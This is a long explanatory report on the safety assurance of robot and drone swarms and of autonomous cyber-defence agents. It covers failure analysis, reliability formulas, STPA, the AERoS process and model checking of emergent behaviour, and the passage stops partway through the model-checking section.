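# Assuring swarms of autonomous machines with systems engineering, and why cyber agents are harder

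## What swarms, cyber agents and assurance are

In engineering, assurance is planned activity that produces justified confidence that a system meets its requirements, including safety requirements. It is part of systems engineering, the discipline of designing, integrating and checking a whole system against its requirements throughout its life. Assurance methods were developed around machines such as aircraft, whose designers can specify in advance what the machine should do in nearly every situation. This is harder to do for swarms and cyber agents. A swarm is a group of robots, drones or boats that divide tasks among themselves. A cyber agent is a program that acts inside computer networks with little or no human direction.

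### Swarms

TU Delft's *Swarm of tiny drones explores unknown environments*, from October 2019, describes a simple swarm of six 33-gram drones that researchers sent into an office to find two dummies standing in for disaster victims. The drones had no map and no pilot. Each one left the base station in its own preferred direction and went round obstacles as it met them. Each also carried a radio chip. Because radio signals weaken with distance, the drones could use signal strength as a rough measure of how close the others were and keep apart. At the end, every drone headed back to a wireless beacon at the base. The six flights together covered the floor, although none of the drones' programs contained a plan for doing so.

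Those drones are a swarm, a group of autonomous machines that coordinate mainly through local rules and local information, without one controller directing each of them. Their coverage of the floor is emergent behaviour, meaning group behaviour that arises from interactions and that no single member's design specifies. Researchers still work on the same task with more sophisticated rules. In *Terrain-Aware Thompson Sampling for Multi-Drone Search and Rescue* (2026), the drones search outdoors for a lost person. They keep a set of probabilities for where the person might be, draw a location at random according to those probabilities, and use it to guide the search, so they visit likely places most often but still check some unlikely ones.

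Some definitions of "swarm" are broader. The US Government Accountability Office's *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023) counts anything from three drones to thousands, including fleets that fly predefined paths or take orders from a ground station. In *Swarm Robotics* (2020), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli doubt that a light show is "true" swarming if each drone follows its own script with no information about the others. Most of the big fleets the public has seen are scripted in this way. Vásárhelyi, who studies bird-like flocking at Eötvös University and runs a drone show company, notes in *Drone swarms* (2026) that the largest real-world fleets, in drone shows and military operations, are centrally controlled.

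For assurance, where decisions are made matters more than whether a system is called a swarm. If a ground station fixes every path before take-off, engineers can check the flight plan, and the same plan will produce much the same flight each time. Swarm members choose their paths in the air, so engineers can check only the rules they follow. Many real systems fall between these two cases. *Report on Applied Research Directions and Future Opportunities for Swarm Systems* (Hepworth, Yaxley and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges in a footnote that its definition of a swarm is incomplete, because some modern swarms also use central coordination.

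A swarm also differs from a team of humans and machines, in which a person works with particular machines and can correct one that drifts. George Mason University's *The new art of herding robots* (2026) describes one swarm project that aims to have one or two people manage hundreds of robots, which rules out a pilot for each robot. The person sets a task for the group and cannot follow every member. Vásárhelyi points out that people who fly drones by hand constantly correct for a wrong altitude or an unsteady hover, often without noticing how much judgement this takes. In a swarm, somebody has to show that the machines can supply that judgement themselves.

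### Cyber agents

Microsoft's security software, Defender, can cut an infected computer off from its network without human approval. In a case Microsoft describes at QNET, a direct-selling company, a user opened a malicious file that used a legitimate Windows utility to fetch more code from the attacker's server. Two detection engines raised alerts within the same second. Defender linked the alerts, found malicious code running on one machine with no sign of spread, and isolated that machine by blocking all its traffic except Defender's own. The isolation took effect 128 seconds after the first alert. It expires after a set time, and staff can lift it earlier. Microsoft says the software isolates a device only on a verdict held to 99% precision, which means about one such verdict in a hundred would be a false alarm.

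A cyber agent is software that chooses and carries out actions in computer networks with little or no human direction, whether for defence, attack or administration. CSET's *Summary of Autonomous Cyber Defense* describes defensive agents more briefly, as systems that "can act without human tasking". Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, interviewed specialists in Britain, the United States and Australia and found that definitions differ in four respects: the agent's tasks, the boundaries that contain it, its authority to carry out its own decisions, and the role left to people.

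Defender's isolation feature is modest on all four counts. It performs one kind of action on one workstation for a limited time, and a person can undo it. At the other extreme, Lohn and colleagues quote a NATO research group's vision of agents that hide in military networks, learn as enemy malware changes, and destroy it mostly on their own. Showing that the isolation feature is safe would give us almost no evidence about the safety of those agents, so no single verdict can cover the risks of all cyber agents.

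The two categories also overlap. Lohn and colleagues expect that defending a network will take many narrow agents passing information to one another, which could amount to a swarm of software. This report contrasts machines that move through physical space with programs that act in networks, and either can operate in groups.

### What assurance promises

*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) quotes the international standard for systems engineering vocabulary, which defines assurance as planned and systematic activities that provide "adequate confidence that an entity will fulfil requirements for quality". *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a more accessible guide from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), last updated in December 2021, describes assurance as gathering evidence, often from different parties, and arranging it into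 a logical argument that shows a decision maker how much confidence a system deserves. The evidence covers both the process (how the developers worked) and the product (how the system behaves in tests). The guide also calls for evidence against the system. Testers should try to make it misbehave, and if they find no problems, they probably did not look hard enough.

Assurance makes harm less likely and provides an estimate of how much less, with a stated degree of confidence. Dstl says plainly that assurance does not guarantee safety. How much assurance a system needs depends on how likely it is to fail, how bad the failure would be, and how widely people use it. For example, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 flying hours will probably never appear in six drones that fly ten hours each, but it will appear about a hundred times in 5,000 drones that fly 200 hours each.

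The targets are far stricter for the most critical systems. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, puts them at around 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, which for a single machine running continuously means one failure in more than 11,000 years on average. No trial can demonstrate that directly, so engineers combine tests with other grounds for trust, which Sifakis lists as formal verification (mathematical proof about a design), fault tolerance and known operating limits.

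The work usually follows a sequence, though in practice the steps overlap and engineers go back to earlier ones.

| Step | What engineers do | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | State what the system must do, and where | Checkable statements and an operating domain: the conditions (place, weather, traffic, task, network) under which the claim of safety holds |
| Hazard analysis | Look for states of the system that can lead to harm, for example by tracing what each part's failure does to the whole (failure mode and effects analysis) | A list of hazards, with a safety requirement for each |
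| Design | Choose parts and rules that meet the requirements | A specification for each part, traceable to the requirement it serves |
| Verification | Check the system against its specification | Test results and sometimes proofs |
| Validation | Check the specification against the real need | A judgement from realistic trials and from users |
| Safety case | Put the evidence in order | A structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment |
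| Monitoring in use | Watch for faults, surprises and use outside the operating domain | Incident records and reasons to revise the safety case |

People often confuse verification with validation. Verification means checking that a swarm meets its specification, for example by measuring whether search drones stay half a metre from walls. Validation means checking that the swarm shows a rescue crew where the victims are soon enough to help them, which it can fail to do even after passing every verification test.

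### Why emergent behaviour troubles the sequence

Engineers often draw the sequence as a V. The left arm goes down from broad requirements through design to small parts, and the right arm goes back up from tests of the parts to tests of the whole. According to Dstl, this works for traditional systems because engineers can break broad intent down into precise low-level requirements, test low-level behaviour easily, and use the breakdown to relate those tests to the behaviour of the whole. For example, if a car's brakes, its steering and the links between them all meet their specifications, engineers have good reason to expect that the car will stop.

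A swarm's task, such as "cover the floor", does not break down into instructions for individual drones. The designer writes the same simple rules for every drone and then finds out what the group does. In 2020, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli knew of no general method that explains how individual rules relate to group behaviour. Six years later, Vásárhelyi still finds it significantly harder to give formal guarantees of safety when behaviour depends on real-time interactions.

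A swarm can therefore be unsafe even if each robot in it is safe. Abeywickrama and colleagues study a swarm of robots that fetch and store coats at public events, and one of the hazards they name is a blocked path. A robot that stops whenever someone comes near is behaving safely, but if twenty robots do this in the same corridor, they could block the way out even though each would pass its own test. The international robot standards that the team reviewed would not catch this problem either, because they cover individual robots but not properties that arise only at the level of the swarm. One robot's failure can also change what its neighbours do, which changes what others do, and the resulting hazard may look nothing like the original failure.

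Testing every combination is infeasible. If each drone can be in any of ten situations, six drones have a million joint situations and twenty have 10²⁰. Dstl adds that when systems share a space but were not designed to work together, problems may start only when they meet, even if each works well alone. It is then unclear who is at fault or which system to change.

Because of emergence, engineers cannot show that a group is trustworthy by testing only its parts. They can still state requirements for the group and test the group against them, as Abeywickrama and colleagues do.

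### Five conditions

The sequence relies on assumptions about the system and its surroundings. The five below are a working list for comparing swarms with cyber agents. They are not a published standard, although most have a counterpart in Dstl's guide.

1. The operating domain has bounds. Evidence from one setting carries no weight in another; Dstl would not expect a vehicle designed for American interstates to do well on British country roads. The bounds must take in bad days as well. For an algorithm, the guide counts inputs from broken sensors and from deliberate attackers as part of what it should expect in use.

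2. Engineers can list the hazards. To do so they need a description of "safe" that fits the setting. A stationary car is safe in a parking space and dangerous on a level crossing. The list must also allow for things that turn up unexpectedly, such as livestock on a road, and for expected things that are missing, such as lane markings.

3. Failures are at least partly independent. One of the Delft drones found a dummy but had a broken camera, and another drone got the picture. Spares help only if the same cause does not disable them too. Suppose that each of six drones has one chance in ten of failing on a flight. If the failures are independent, all six fail together once in a million flights. Add a software fault that grounds every drone at once on one flight in a hundred, and the loss of the whole group becomes about ten thousand times more likely. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.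 Dstl's guide advises checking redundant systems for shared weaknesses, such as common training data.

4. Tests resemble use. Much of the testing of autonomous systems happens in simulation, and a simulator that leaves out wind, or users, or attackers can give high marks in the wrong subject. Dstl warns that a test environment which suits one algorithm may not suit the next.

5. A fallback works in time. A simple monitor can step in when a complex controller fails and bring the system to a safe state (engineers call one form of this runtime assurance). The arrangement needs a state that really is safe and enough time to reach it. Deciding to turn three seconds after hitting the tree, in Dstl's example, is no use.

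A system does not have to meet all five conditions perfectly, and one condition can partly make up for another. A dependable fallback, for instance, makes an incomplete list of hazards less dangerous. But each unmet condition leaves a gap in the safety case that other evidence has to fill.

This report tests the claim that engineers can make physical swarms meet most of these conditions, and that cyber agents meet fewer of them, mainly because networks keep changing, contain opponents and run the same software in many places. The closest published claim is stronger and somewhat different. In *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks*, Sifakis, Li and colleagues (2025) write that, perception aside, autonomous telecommunication networks pose problems "infinitely more difficult" than those of autonomous cars. Most of the team work for Huawei, which builds such networks, so they know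 the difficulties at first hand. But they compare a network full of agents with a car, not with a swarm, and they are concerned more with running networks than with defending them. They also consider it impracticable to analyse risks exhaustively at the design stage for autonomous systems in general. If they are right, the second condition is in doubt for swarms too.

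## Listing and counting the ways a swarm can fail

Attempts to analyse a swarm's failures on paper go back at least to July 2004, when Alan Winfield, Christopher Harper and Julien Nembrini proposed "swarm engineering" at a workshop in Santa Monica. *Towards dependable swarms and a new discipline of swarm engineering* (Winfield, Harper and Nembrini, 2005) describes it as a fusion of dependable systems engineering, the set of methods behind safety-critical machines, and swarm intelligence, the study of how useful group behaviour arises from simple members, as in ant colonies. The three researchers looked for swarm research that could serve each of the usual stages of engineering: analysis, design and test. Some of the tools existed, but many did not.

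Winfield, Harper and Nembrini, in *Towards the Application of Swarm Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems*, then asked whether swarms could suit safety-critical work, where a failure can endanger life. They were considering power grids and air traffic control as well as robots. Those systems cover wide areas but depend on hierarchies of command, which may already be as large as anyone can verify. They argued that emergent systems should in principle be no harder to validate than other complex systems, even though a swarm's group behaviour isn't written down anywhere for an engineer to check, and that simple robots with few rules are easier to analyse individually. But they knew of no swarm in real use, so nobody had yet had to validate one formally. They concluded only that the idea deserved further investigation.

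### Six faults in one robot

Their main evidence was a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which *Safety in Numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2005) sets out in full. The swarm's task is to find an object and surround it, as marine robots might surround an oil slick. The robots do not know where they are. Each has a short-range radio, sensors for avoiding collisions, and a longer-range sensor that detects the target, or "beacon".

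One rule keeps the group together. Each robot repeatedly broadcasts its own identity and those of its neighbours. When it loses contact with a neighbour, say robot A, it counts how many of its remaining neighbours are still in contact with A. If the count is at or below a threshold, normally two or three, the robot is probably leaving the swarm, so it turns round. Once it has more connections, it picks a new direction at random. A robot that detects the beacon raises its threshold to infinity, so it turns back whenever it loses contact with a neighbour. The resulting difference in movement between robots that detect the beacon and those that do not draws the whole group towards it. The swarm shows five group behaviours: it stays together, maintains a radio network, moves to the beacon, avoids obstacles and surrounds the beacon.

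Winfield and Nembrini listed six faults a robot could have and traced each through all five behaviours. They assumed that a fault affects under 5% of the swarm at a time.

| What fails | What the robot does | Effect on the group |
|---|---|---|
| Motors | Stays put but keeps transmitting | Serious: holds the group back whenever it has to move |
| Radio | Loses the swarm and wanders off | Minor: a stray robot is loose in the area |
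| Collision sensors | May hit obstacles or the target | Minor: the other robots steer round it |
| Beacon sensor | Cannot detect the target | None, or a slight slowing |
| Control system | Drives away or, at worst, stops while still transmitting | Minor if it leaves, serious if it stops |
| Everything, for example through loss of power | Stays put and goes silent | None: the others avoid it like any obstacle |

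Total failure of a robot is the fault that harms the group least, because the dead robot stops transmitting and the others treat it as part of the environment. A robot with failed motors still broadcasts its presence. When its neighbours move out of range, the rule that keeps the swarm together turns them back, so the stationary robot anchors the group. Simulations suggested that the group could sometimes pull free.

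Six faults and five behaviours make 30 combinations. Winfield and Nembrini rated six of these combinations as serious, nine as minor and fifteen as harmless, and concluded that the swarm is robust. They added that this robustness "comes for free", because the designer makes no special effort to achieve it.

The tally makes the swarm look safer than it is. All six serious combinations fall in the three behaviours that require movement, and the swarm cannot surround anything without moving, so a motor failure threatens every mission. The tally also leaves out how often each fault occurs. The paper says the motor drive is probably the robot's least reliable part, but later assumes that motor-only failures are much rarer than total failures.

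The analysis covers only random faults inside robots. It excludes radio noise, which Nembrini had studied separately, and design errors, which the paper leaves to other methods, such as writing the intended group behaviour in formal logic and trying to prove it.

### Counting the robots

To turn a list of faults into a probability of swarm failure, engineers need to know how many working robots the task requires. Winfield and Nembrini argue that one is not enough, because a lone robot cannot surround anything or be drawn to the beacon by its neighbours. They therefore reject the calculation that counts a swarm as failed only when every robot has failed. By that calculation, ten robots that each have a 5% chance of failing would fail as a swarm about once in ten trillion missions.

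Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, instead treat the swarm as a k-out-of-N system, which works as long as at least k of its N robots do. If each robot works with probability r, independently of the others, then:

P(at least k work) = the sum, for i from k to N, of C(N, i) × rⁱ × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻ⁱ

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots out of N. If a task needs seven of ten robots and each is 95% reliable, the chance that all ten work is 59.9%. The chance that exactly nine work is 31.5%, exactly eight 7.5%, and exactly seven 1.0%. These add up to about 99.9%, so the swarm fails about 0.1% of the time, nearly fifty times less often than a single robot.

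A common-cause failure undoes much of that advantage. Suppose all ten robots run the same software, and a fault in it stops them all on 1% of missions. The chance of failure becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1%, which is eleven times as high. Adding robots would hardly help. With twenty robots and seven still needed, independent failures would add almost nothing to the total, but the 1% would remain. Halving the chance of the software fault would bring the total down to about 0.6%.

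Winfield and his co-authors repeatedly claim that a swarm has no common-mode failure point, meaning that it has no leader or central computer whose loss would stop everything. That is an advantage over a fleet that depends on one ground station. But the FMEA also relies on the robots being identical, so that an analyst need consider only one robot's faults, and identical robots have the same bugs. They may also share a radio channel or a bad batch of batteries. The FMEA treats a control failure as affecting one robot or a few, whereas shared software can fail on every machine at once, as it has in computer networks.

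Extra robots can make a swarm less reliable even when failures have no shared cause. Winfield and Nembrini tried a model in which a single robot with failed motors anchors the swarm and stops it, while dead robots stop it only if all of them die. If p₁ is the chance that a robot's motors fail and p₆ the chance that it dies completely, the swarm's reliability is (1 − p₁)ᴺ − p₆ᴺ, where N is the number of robots. With p₁ at 0.1% and p₆ at 10%, the best size is only three or four robots. A swarm of a hundred would be about 90% reliable, because each robot adds another chance of a motor failure. The model is crude, since a real swarm can sometimes drag itself free of an anchored robot and cannot work with a single survivor. Winfield and Nembrini attach a "health warning" to the result, but they also take it as a reason to make motor failures rarer or less harmful.

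### Why a larger swarm can be less reliable

Bjerknes and Winfield studied the question in the laboratory with ten e-pucks, small robots designed for teaching. Their swarm uses a slightly different rule to move towards an infrared beacon. Any robot that has not had to avoid a collision for 2.5 seconds turns towards its estimate of the swarm's centre. Robots in the beacon's light keep a little further from their neighbours than robots in shadow, and this small difference pushes the group towards the light. No robot can tell which direction the light comes from, so none could reach the beacon alone, and in the experiments it took at least five robots to get there.

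Bjerknes and Winfield had no failure records for their own robots, so they used a mean time between failures of eight hours from a study of 13 robots from three manufacturers. With k set at five, the formula gives a first estimate that the ten-robot swarm is about 99.5% reliable over 100 minutes, 92% over 200 minutes and 29% over eight hours. At its measured speed of 12.4 centimetres a minute, the swarm travels about 12 metres in 100 minutes.

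These figures leave out anchoring. To measure it, Bjerknes and Winfield disabled robots on purpose and timed how long it took all the others to get clear, which they call self-repair. They did ten runs of each kind.

| Fault introduced | Mean time to get clear |
|---|---|
| None (time to pass a robot that causes no delay) | 328 seconds |
| One dead robot | 387 seconds |
| Two dead robots | 453 seconds |
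| One robot with failed motors | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with failed motors | 1,279 seconds, with only six of ten runs reaching the beacon |

The results support the FMEA's ranking. The extra minute with one dead robot may be chance, because it is small compared with the variation between runs (standard deviations of 132 seconds with the dead robot and 174 without). One robot with failed motors more than doubled the time. With two such robots, the swarm broke down completely in four of ten runs, and in the other six, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the failed ones.

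Bjerknes and Winfield then worked out how self-repair time depends on the size of the swarm. With N robots, the swarm's speed is inversely proportional to √N and its diameter is proportional to √N. On average the swarm has to travel half its diameter to leave a failed robot behind, so self-repair time is proportional to N, at about 88 seconds per robot. More robots therefore fail while a larger swarm is getting clear.

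For 40 robots, self-repair takes about 59 minutes. With a mean time between failures of eight hours, four or five more robots can be expected to fail in that time. The ten-robot trials suggested that a swarm can cope with failed motors in about a tenth of its members, or four of the 40. Bjerknes and Winfield therefore put the swarm's reliability at 0.5, meaning it is about as likely to stall as to keep moving. Making each robot more reliable helps far more than adding robots. When they raise the mean time between failures from 8 to 24 hours, the largest swarm that is still 90% reliable grows from 20 robots to 70.

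The figure of 40 is rough. It assumes that the one-tenth allowance for ten robots holds for much larger groups, uses a failure rate from other machines, and treats every failure as the worst kind. It also applies to only one algorithm. Bjerknes and Winfield acknowledge most of this, but answer that a single counterexample refutes the assumption that swarms are robust and scalable by default. They are right, though other swarms may do much better. They distinguish teamwork, in which the behaviour needs several robots, from parallel work, in which any robot could do the job alone but more of them finish sooner. The Delft drones are closer to parallel work, since a drone with a dead motor leaves part of the floor unsearched but does not hold the others back.

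For swarms that depend on teamwork, Bjerknes and Winfield propose something like an immune system, in which robots detect a faulty neighbour and stop it from influencing them. They expect a partly failed robot to be very difficult to detect and even harder to isolate from its neighbours. Millard (2016), in *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems*, works on detection and agrees that adding more robots does not make up for partly failed ones. Fault tolerance in these swarms is therefore not automatic, because a designer has to build such a mechanism and someone has to check it.

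Winfield (2015) wrote in his lecture slides, *From robot swarms to ethical robots*, that "we need to revise our assumptions" about robustness and scalability, but added that swarms still tolerate faults well. In *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world*, Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025) still repeated the older view that robustness comes for free and that a swarm has no common-mode failure point. The experiments support the narrower claim that this kind of swarm tolerates a few dead robots well.

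### Accidents in which nothing breaks

FMEA starts from a broken part, so it doesn't list the case where the coat-carrying robots each stop correctly when someone comes near and together block the way out. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is designed to catch such cases. Leveson explains in the *STPA Handbook* that accidents can also come from unsafe interactions between components, "none of which may have failed". STPA therefore treats safety as a control problem and examines which person or machine commands which, and what information comes back.

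The analysis has four steps. Engineers first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a blocked exit. They then draw the control structure, showing every controller, command and feedback signal. Next they ask how each command could be unsafe. The University of York's *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour* recommends checking whether the command is correct, comes at the right time and lasts for the right length of time. For the coat-carrying robots, "stop" is the right command when a person steps in front, but it becomes unsafe if twenty robots obey it for a full minute in the same corridor. Finally, engineers work out what could cause the unsafe behaviour. For example, people might queue behind the stopped robots, which then stay stopped because people are nearby. The remedy would be a new requirement, such as that robots in a corridor always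 leave a lane free, rather than a repair to any robot.

The method is fairly new to drone swarms. An earlier paper co-written by Drysdale, of the US Army's Data and Analysis Center, applied STPA to an abstract model of several drones under one human supervisor, and noted that hazard analysis of such systems was largely unexplored. Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) used data from real flights in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*. They work at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, which runs a drone swarm programme called Valkyrie. Valkyrie's five-day operator course has a day and a half of teaching, a day in a simulator and two and a half days of flying. Trainees control up to three drones and switch between two roles. The mission operator assigns tasks and watches what the drones find, while the vehicle operator handles launch, landing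 and batteries.

The team used a version of STPA extended to cover coordination, which examines nine elements such as authority, communication and predictability. They applied it to sessions on 1 February 2024. High gusts interrupted one session, and the trainees completed another in poor visibility under low cloud. Three problems stood out:

- Operators sometimes could not tell whether a message was an order or a suggestion from a colleague, particularly while they were switching roles, and this delayed tasks.
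- Alerts such as "new detection" arrived so often with several drones in the air that operators missed some cues.
- The automatic fallbacks worked reliably when a radio link dropped or a battery ran low, but operators were unsure which sensor the system would favour and whether a drone would carry on with its task.

An FMEA would probably have missed all three, because every drone was doing what its designers intended. The third also suggests that a fallback can lead to trouble even when the machine's action is safe, if the person in charge expects something else and intervenes. Stensrud and colleagues recommend that the interface show the status of each task and who has authority, and that training include more scenarios with active opponents.

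It is less clear how much of this came from STPA. Observers had already recorded coordination problems on the course, and those records prompted the analysis. Stensrud and colleagues did not run an FMEA on the same sessions. They conclude that the resulting changes improved clarity and predictability, but report no before-and-after measurements. An operator can also follow each of three drones individually. With three hundred, the list of commands might stay short, but most interactions would be between drones. Their neighbours would keep changing, so the control structure would have to describe kinds of contact instead of fixed links.

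### Goals, roles and wider harms

Armies plan to team swarms with people and other kinds of machine. The Australian Army's project for this, hyper-teaming, combines air and ground systems for surveillance and reconnaissance. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams* (Assaad, Australian Army Journal, 2025) lists five matters to settle before such a team grows: agency, goals, information, communication and interdependencies.

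Agency here means whether planners should treat the swarm as one agent or as many. Assaad's example is a group of drones mapping a large area. If each drone can map only its own segment, losing one leaves a gap in the map, so planners need to set and monitor a goal for every drone. If the remaining drones can divide up the lost drone's segment among themselves, the swarm acts as one agent, and planners can set and monitor a single goal.

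How members communicate depends on how the group is organized. A self-healing swarm coordinates itself without a person managing the messages. In a human-machine team, members have distinct roles, and somebody has to decide who tells whom what, when and in which form. Hyper-teaming needs both arrangements at once. It also needs checks on any information that safety depends on, and even a few minutes' delay for those checks can disrupt an operation.

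Assaad gives four rules for goals. A goal should be specific, belong clearly either to one member or to the whole group, have a time limit, and be measurable, so that it is clear whether the team has met it. The time limit matters because members rely on each other's results. If one machine reports after 10 minutes and another after 30, the first report may be out of date by the time the second arrives.

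Under the framework, commanders of a hyper-team should define each platform's goals before the operation, agree how to check them, map which members depend on which, and watch the points where one failure would spread. According to the framework, air and ground machines also follow different safety standards, which someone will have to reconcile. The case study is a thought exercise with no trial data, so it offers planners useful questions but no evidence that answering them makes a team safer.

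Earlier swarm research raises doubts about two parts of the framework. Winfield and Nembrini point out that swarm robots often cannot tell when their task is complete, and that success is usually a matter of degree, such as how densely the robots surround a target. A yes-or-no goal would need an agreed threshold and someone outside the swarm to check whether it had been met. Assaad describes self-healing swarms as generally more robust and scalable than human-machine teams, and suggests monitoring only the global goal. But in the e-puck trials, one robot with failed motors could hold up the whole group. A commander who watched only the group's progress would see it slow down without knowing why.

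The 2025 paper by Winfield and colleagues extends the list of hazards beyond physical harm by adapting BS 8611, a British standard for ethical risk assessment that also covers psychological, social and environmental harm. The team assesses each robot and then the swarm as a whole in four fictional examples: neighbourhood couriers, firefighting drones, floating pollution sensors and microscopic robots that treat cancer. Several of the risks arise only in groups. Couriers might gather outside a hospital entrance, and floating sensors might clump together. Even if the 30 firefighting drones work perfectly, they might put out a controlled burn or a barbecue. The team rates this risk as high and would require a human to approve each intervention.

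The ratings of high, medium and low are the team's estimates, and Winfield and colleagues call the process subjective. They advise including people without technical backgrounds, who may think of things engineers do not. Because the list will still be incomplete, they also want data logging, investigation of near misses and a governance board that can order changes. The board would watch a new swarm closely for a probationary period, relax its oversight if few surprises occurred, and tighten it again after a serious accident. Winfield and colleagues know of no work yet on how to investigate an accident caused by a swarm.

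### Where paper analysis stops

All of these methods depend on somebody thinking of the hazard. Winfield and Nembrini say that no formal method exists for finding hazards, and that engineers have to rely on "extreme brainstorming". STPA gives the brainstorming more structure because analysts ask the same questions about every command, but they will still miss any interaction that isn't in the control diagram. A long list shows that the analysts were thorough, but they can't tell from it how many hazards they missed.

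Paper analysis also needs numbers that only experiments can supply. The FMEA correctly predicted that a robot with failed motors would anchor the swarm, but not that healthy robots would get stuck as well, or that two motor failures among ten robots would stop the swarm in four runs out of ten. Those results changed the value of k, though not the formula. Under the five-robot minimum, a swarm of ten could lose half its members and keep moving. After the trials, Bjerknes and Winfield allowed it only one robot with failed motors. For this reason AERoS, the process that Abeywickrama and colleagues apply to their coat-carrying robots, also includes simulation and laboratory trials.

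## Proof, simulation and laboratory robots: one swarm assured step by step

Researchers at the University of Bristol want a swarm of robots to run the cloakroom at events with 50 to 10,000 guests. Jackets go into small box-like carriers. A robot drives under a carrier, lifts it and takes it where it needs to go. Abeywickrama and colleagues used this swarm to develop AERoS, short for "assurance of emergent behaviour in autonomous robotic swarms". In a second study, Bristol researchers checked a small version of the swarm with a mathematical model, two simulators and real robots.

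### The six stages of AERoS

Engineers following AERoS work through six stages, and go back to earlier ones when a later stage turns up a problem.

| Stage | What engineers do | What it produces for the cloakroom |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Describe the setting, the robots and the hazards | Hazards such as a blocked path; a list of what each robot can sense and share; safety requirements for the swarm as a whole |
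| 2. Safety requirements | Turn these into limits that a test can measure | 28 example limits on collisions, stationary robots, behaviour near people and floor conditions |
| 3. Data | Decide what the tests must cover and how to score them | Test conditions, such as slopes of up to 20 degrees and every listed fault; a definition of "delivered" (all four feet of the box in the zone and no robot touching it) |
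| 4. Behaviour model | Write the rules for a single robot and see what the group does | A candidate set of rules and a log of the reasons for them |
| 5. Verification | Check the group's behaviour against each limit from stage 2 | A log of which limits the swarm meets |
| 6. Deployment | Put the rules on real robots and test them in realistic settings | A list of expected differences between tests and use; results from, for example, a closed-off storage area |

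Three of the 28 limits give an idea of the rest:

- The swarm has fewer than one collision at over 0.5 metres per second in a day of fault-free operation.
- Fewer than 10% of the robots are stationary outside the delivery site at any time. A robot counts as stationary once it has not moved for more than 10 seconds.
- A robot within three metres of a guest travels at less than 0.25 metres per second.

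Engineers could set a speed limit or a collision limit for a robot working alone, but the limit on stationary robots makes sense only for a group, and how strict it is depends on the size of the swarm. One stationary robot in a swarm of five is 20% of the swarm, which breaks the limit. In a swarm of 100, nine robots may stand still at once. The Bristol robots are 25 centimetres wide, so four side by side could fill a doorway. A swarm could therefore meet this limit and still block an exit, so the exit needs its own limit, which the later study adds.

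Other limits apply when robots fail. For example, if half the robots lose the motors on half of their wheels, the number of stationary robots must rise by less than 10%. The e-puck swarm would struggle to meet such a limit, but the cloakroom robots do not have to stay together, so a stuck robot is mainly an obstacle.

Abeywickrama and colleagues chose the thresholds based on the hazards, what they could measure and what the robots can realistically do. A safety engineer reviewed the limits, and the team tried all but one in a simulated copy of its four-metre-square laboratory. The exception was a condition that the swarm works only where people carry devices that tell the robots where they are. Organisers might find this hard to enforce with 10,000 guests. Neither the review nor the simulation involved a real crowd, so the claim that 0.25 metres per second is slow enough depends on the engineers'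 judgement.

### What AERoS changes in the guidance it adapts

AERoS takes its six stages from *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). AMLAS mainly covers components that learn from labelled examples before they go into use, such as a self-driving car's pedestrian detector. Engineers start from a requirement for the detector, for instance that it locates people correctly at a crossing 50 metres away. They translate this into a requirement that a learned model can meet, for example that the box it draws around each person in an image is at most 10% larger than necessary. They then examine the training data, the training itself and the finished model.

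A swarm may have no learned component, but its behaviour is hard to predict because the robots interact, so AERoS adapts the AMLAS guidance. The requirements cover the whole swarm, including what it may do when some of its robots are faulty. The data stage covers what robots can sense and share locally (in one example, only with others within five metres) and the number and kinds of tests to run. In the fourth stage, engineers can write the robots' rules by hand, copy them from nature or evolve them in software, instead of training a model as in AMLAS.

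Both processes end each stage with a template for part of the safety argument. Once engineers have filled in all six with evidence, they have a safety case. Abeywickrama and colleagues print only the first template and leave a worked example of the entire process for later, so the cloakroom has only parts of a safety case. Work with AMLAS has gone further. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for the pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system, using a process that calls for 34 items of evidence. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the guidance again, for machines that learn by trial and error.

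### How model checking works

At the verification stage, engineers pick a method to suit each requirement. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest simulation or physical tests for robots with faulty wheels, whose motion is hard to put into equations. For the limit on stationary robots, they suggest analysing the probabilities mathematically, which engineers can do with model checking.

A test shows what a swarm did on one occasion. Model checking covers everything that a simplified description of the swarm allows it to do. It takes three steps:

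1. An engineer describes the swarm as a set of states and lists which state can follow which. A state records everything that matters at one moment, such as where each robot is and which way it faces.
2. The engineer writes the requirement in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. "Always, no robot is at the fire exit" is a requirement of this kind.
3. A program works through every state the swarm can reach. If one of them breaks the requirement, the program prints the steps that lead there, which engineers call a counterexample. If none does, the program has proved the requirement for the model, though not for the robots.

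Model checking of emergent swarm behaviour goes back to 2011. Winfield, Sa and colleagues had already written a swarm's rules in temporal logic in *On Formal Specification of Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems*. Dixon, Winfield and Fisher (2011) then ran a model checker on a swarm algorithm in *Towards Temporal Verification of Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems*. *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, by Dixon, Winfield and colleagues, gives a longer account of the work.

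They studied the alpha algorithm, a simpler relative of the rule that keeps Winfield and Nembrini's swarm together. A robot turns round when the number of others within radio range falls below a threshold. In the model, the robots move on a small grid whose edges wrap around, so a robot leaving at the top reappears at the bottom. The requirement is that no robot loses contact for good.

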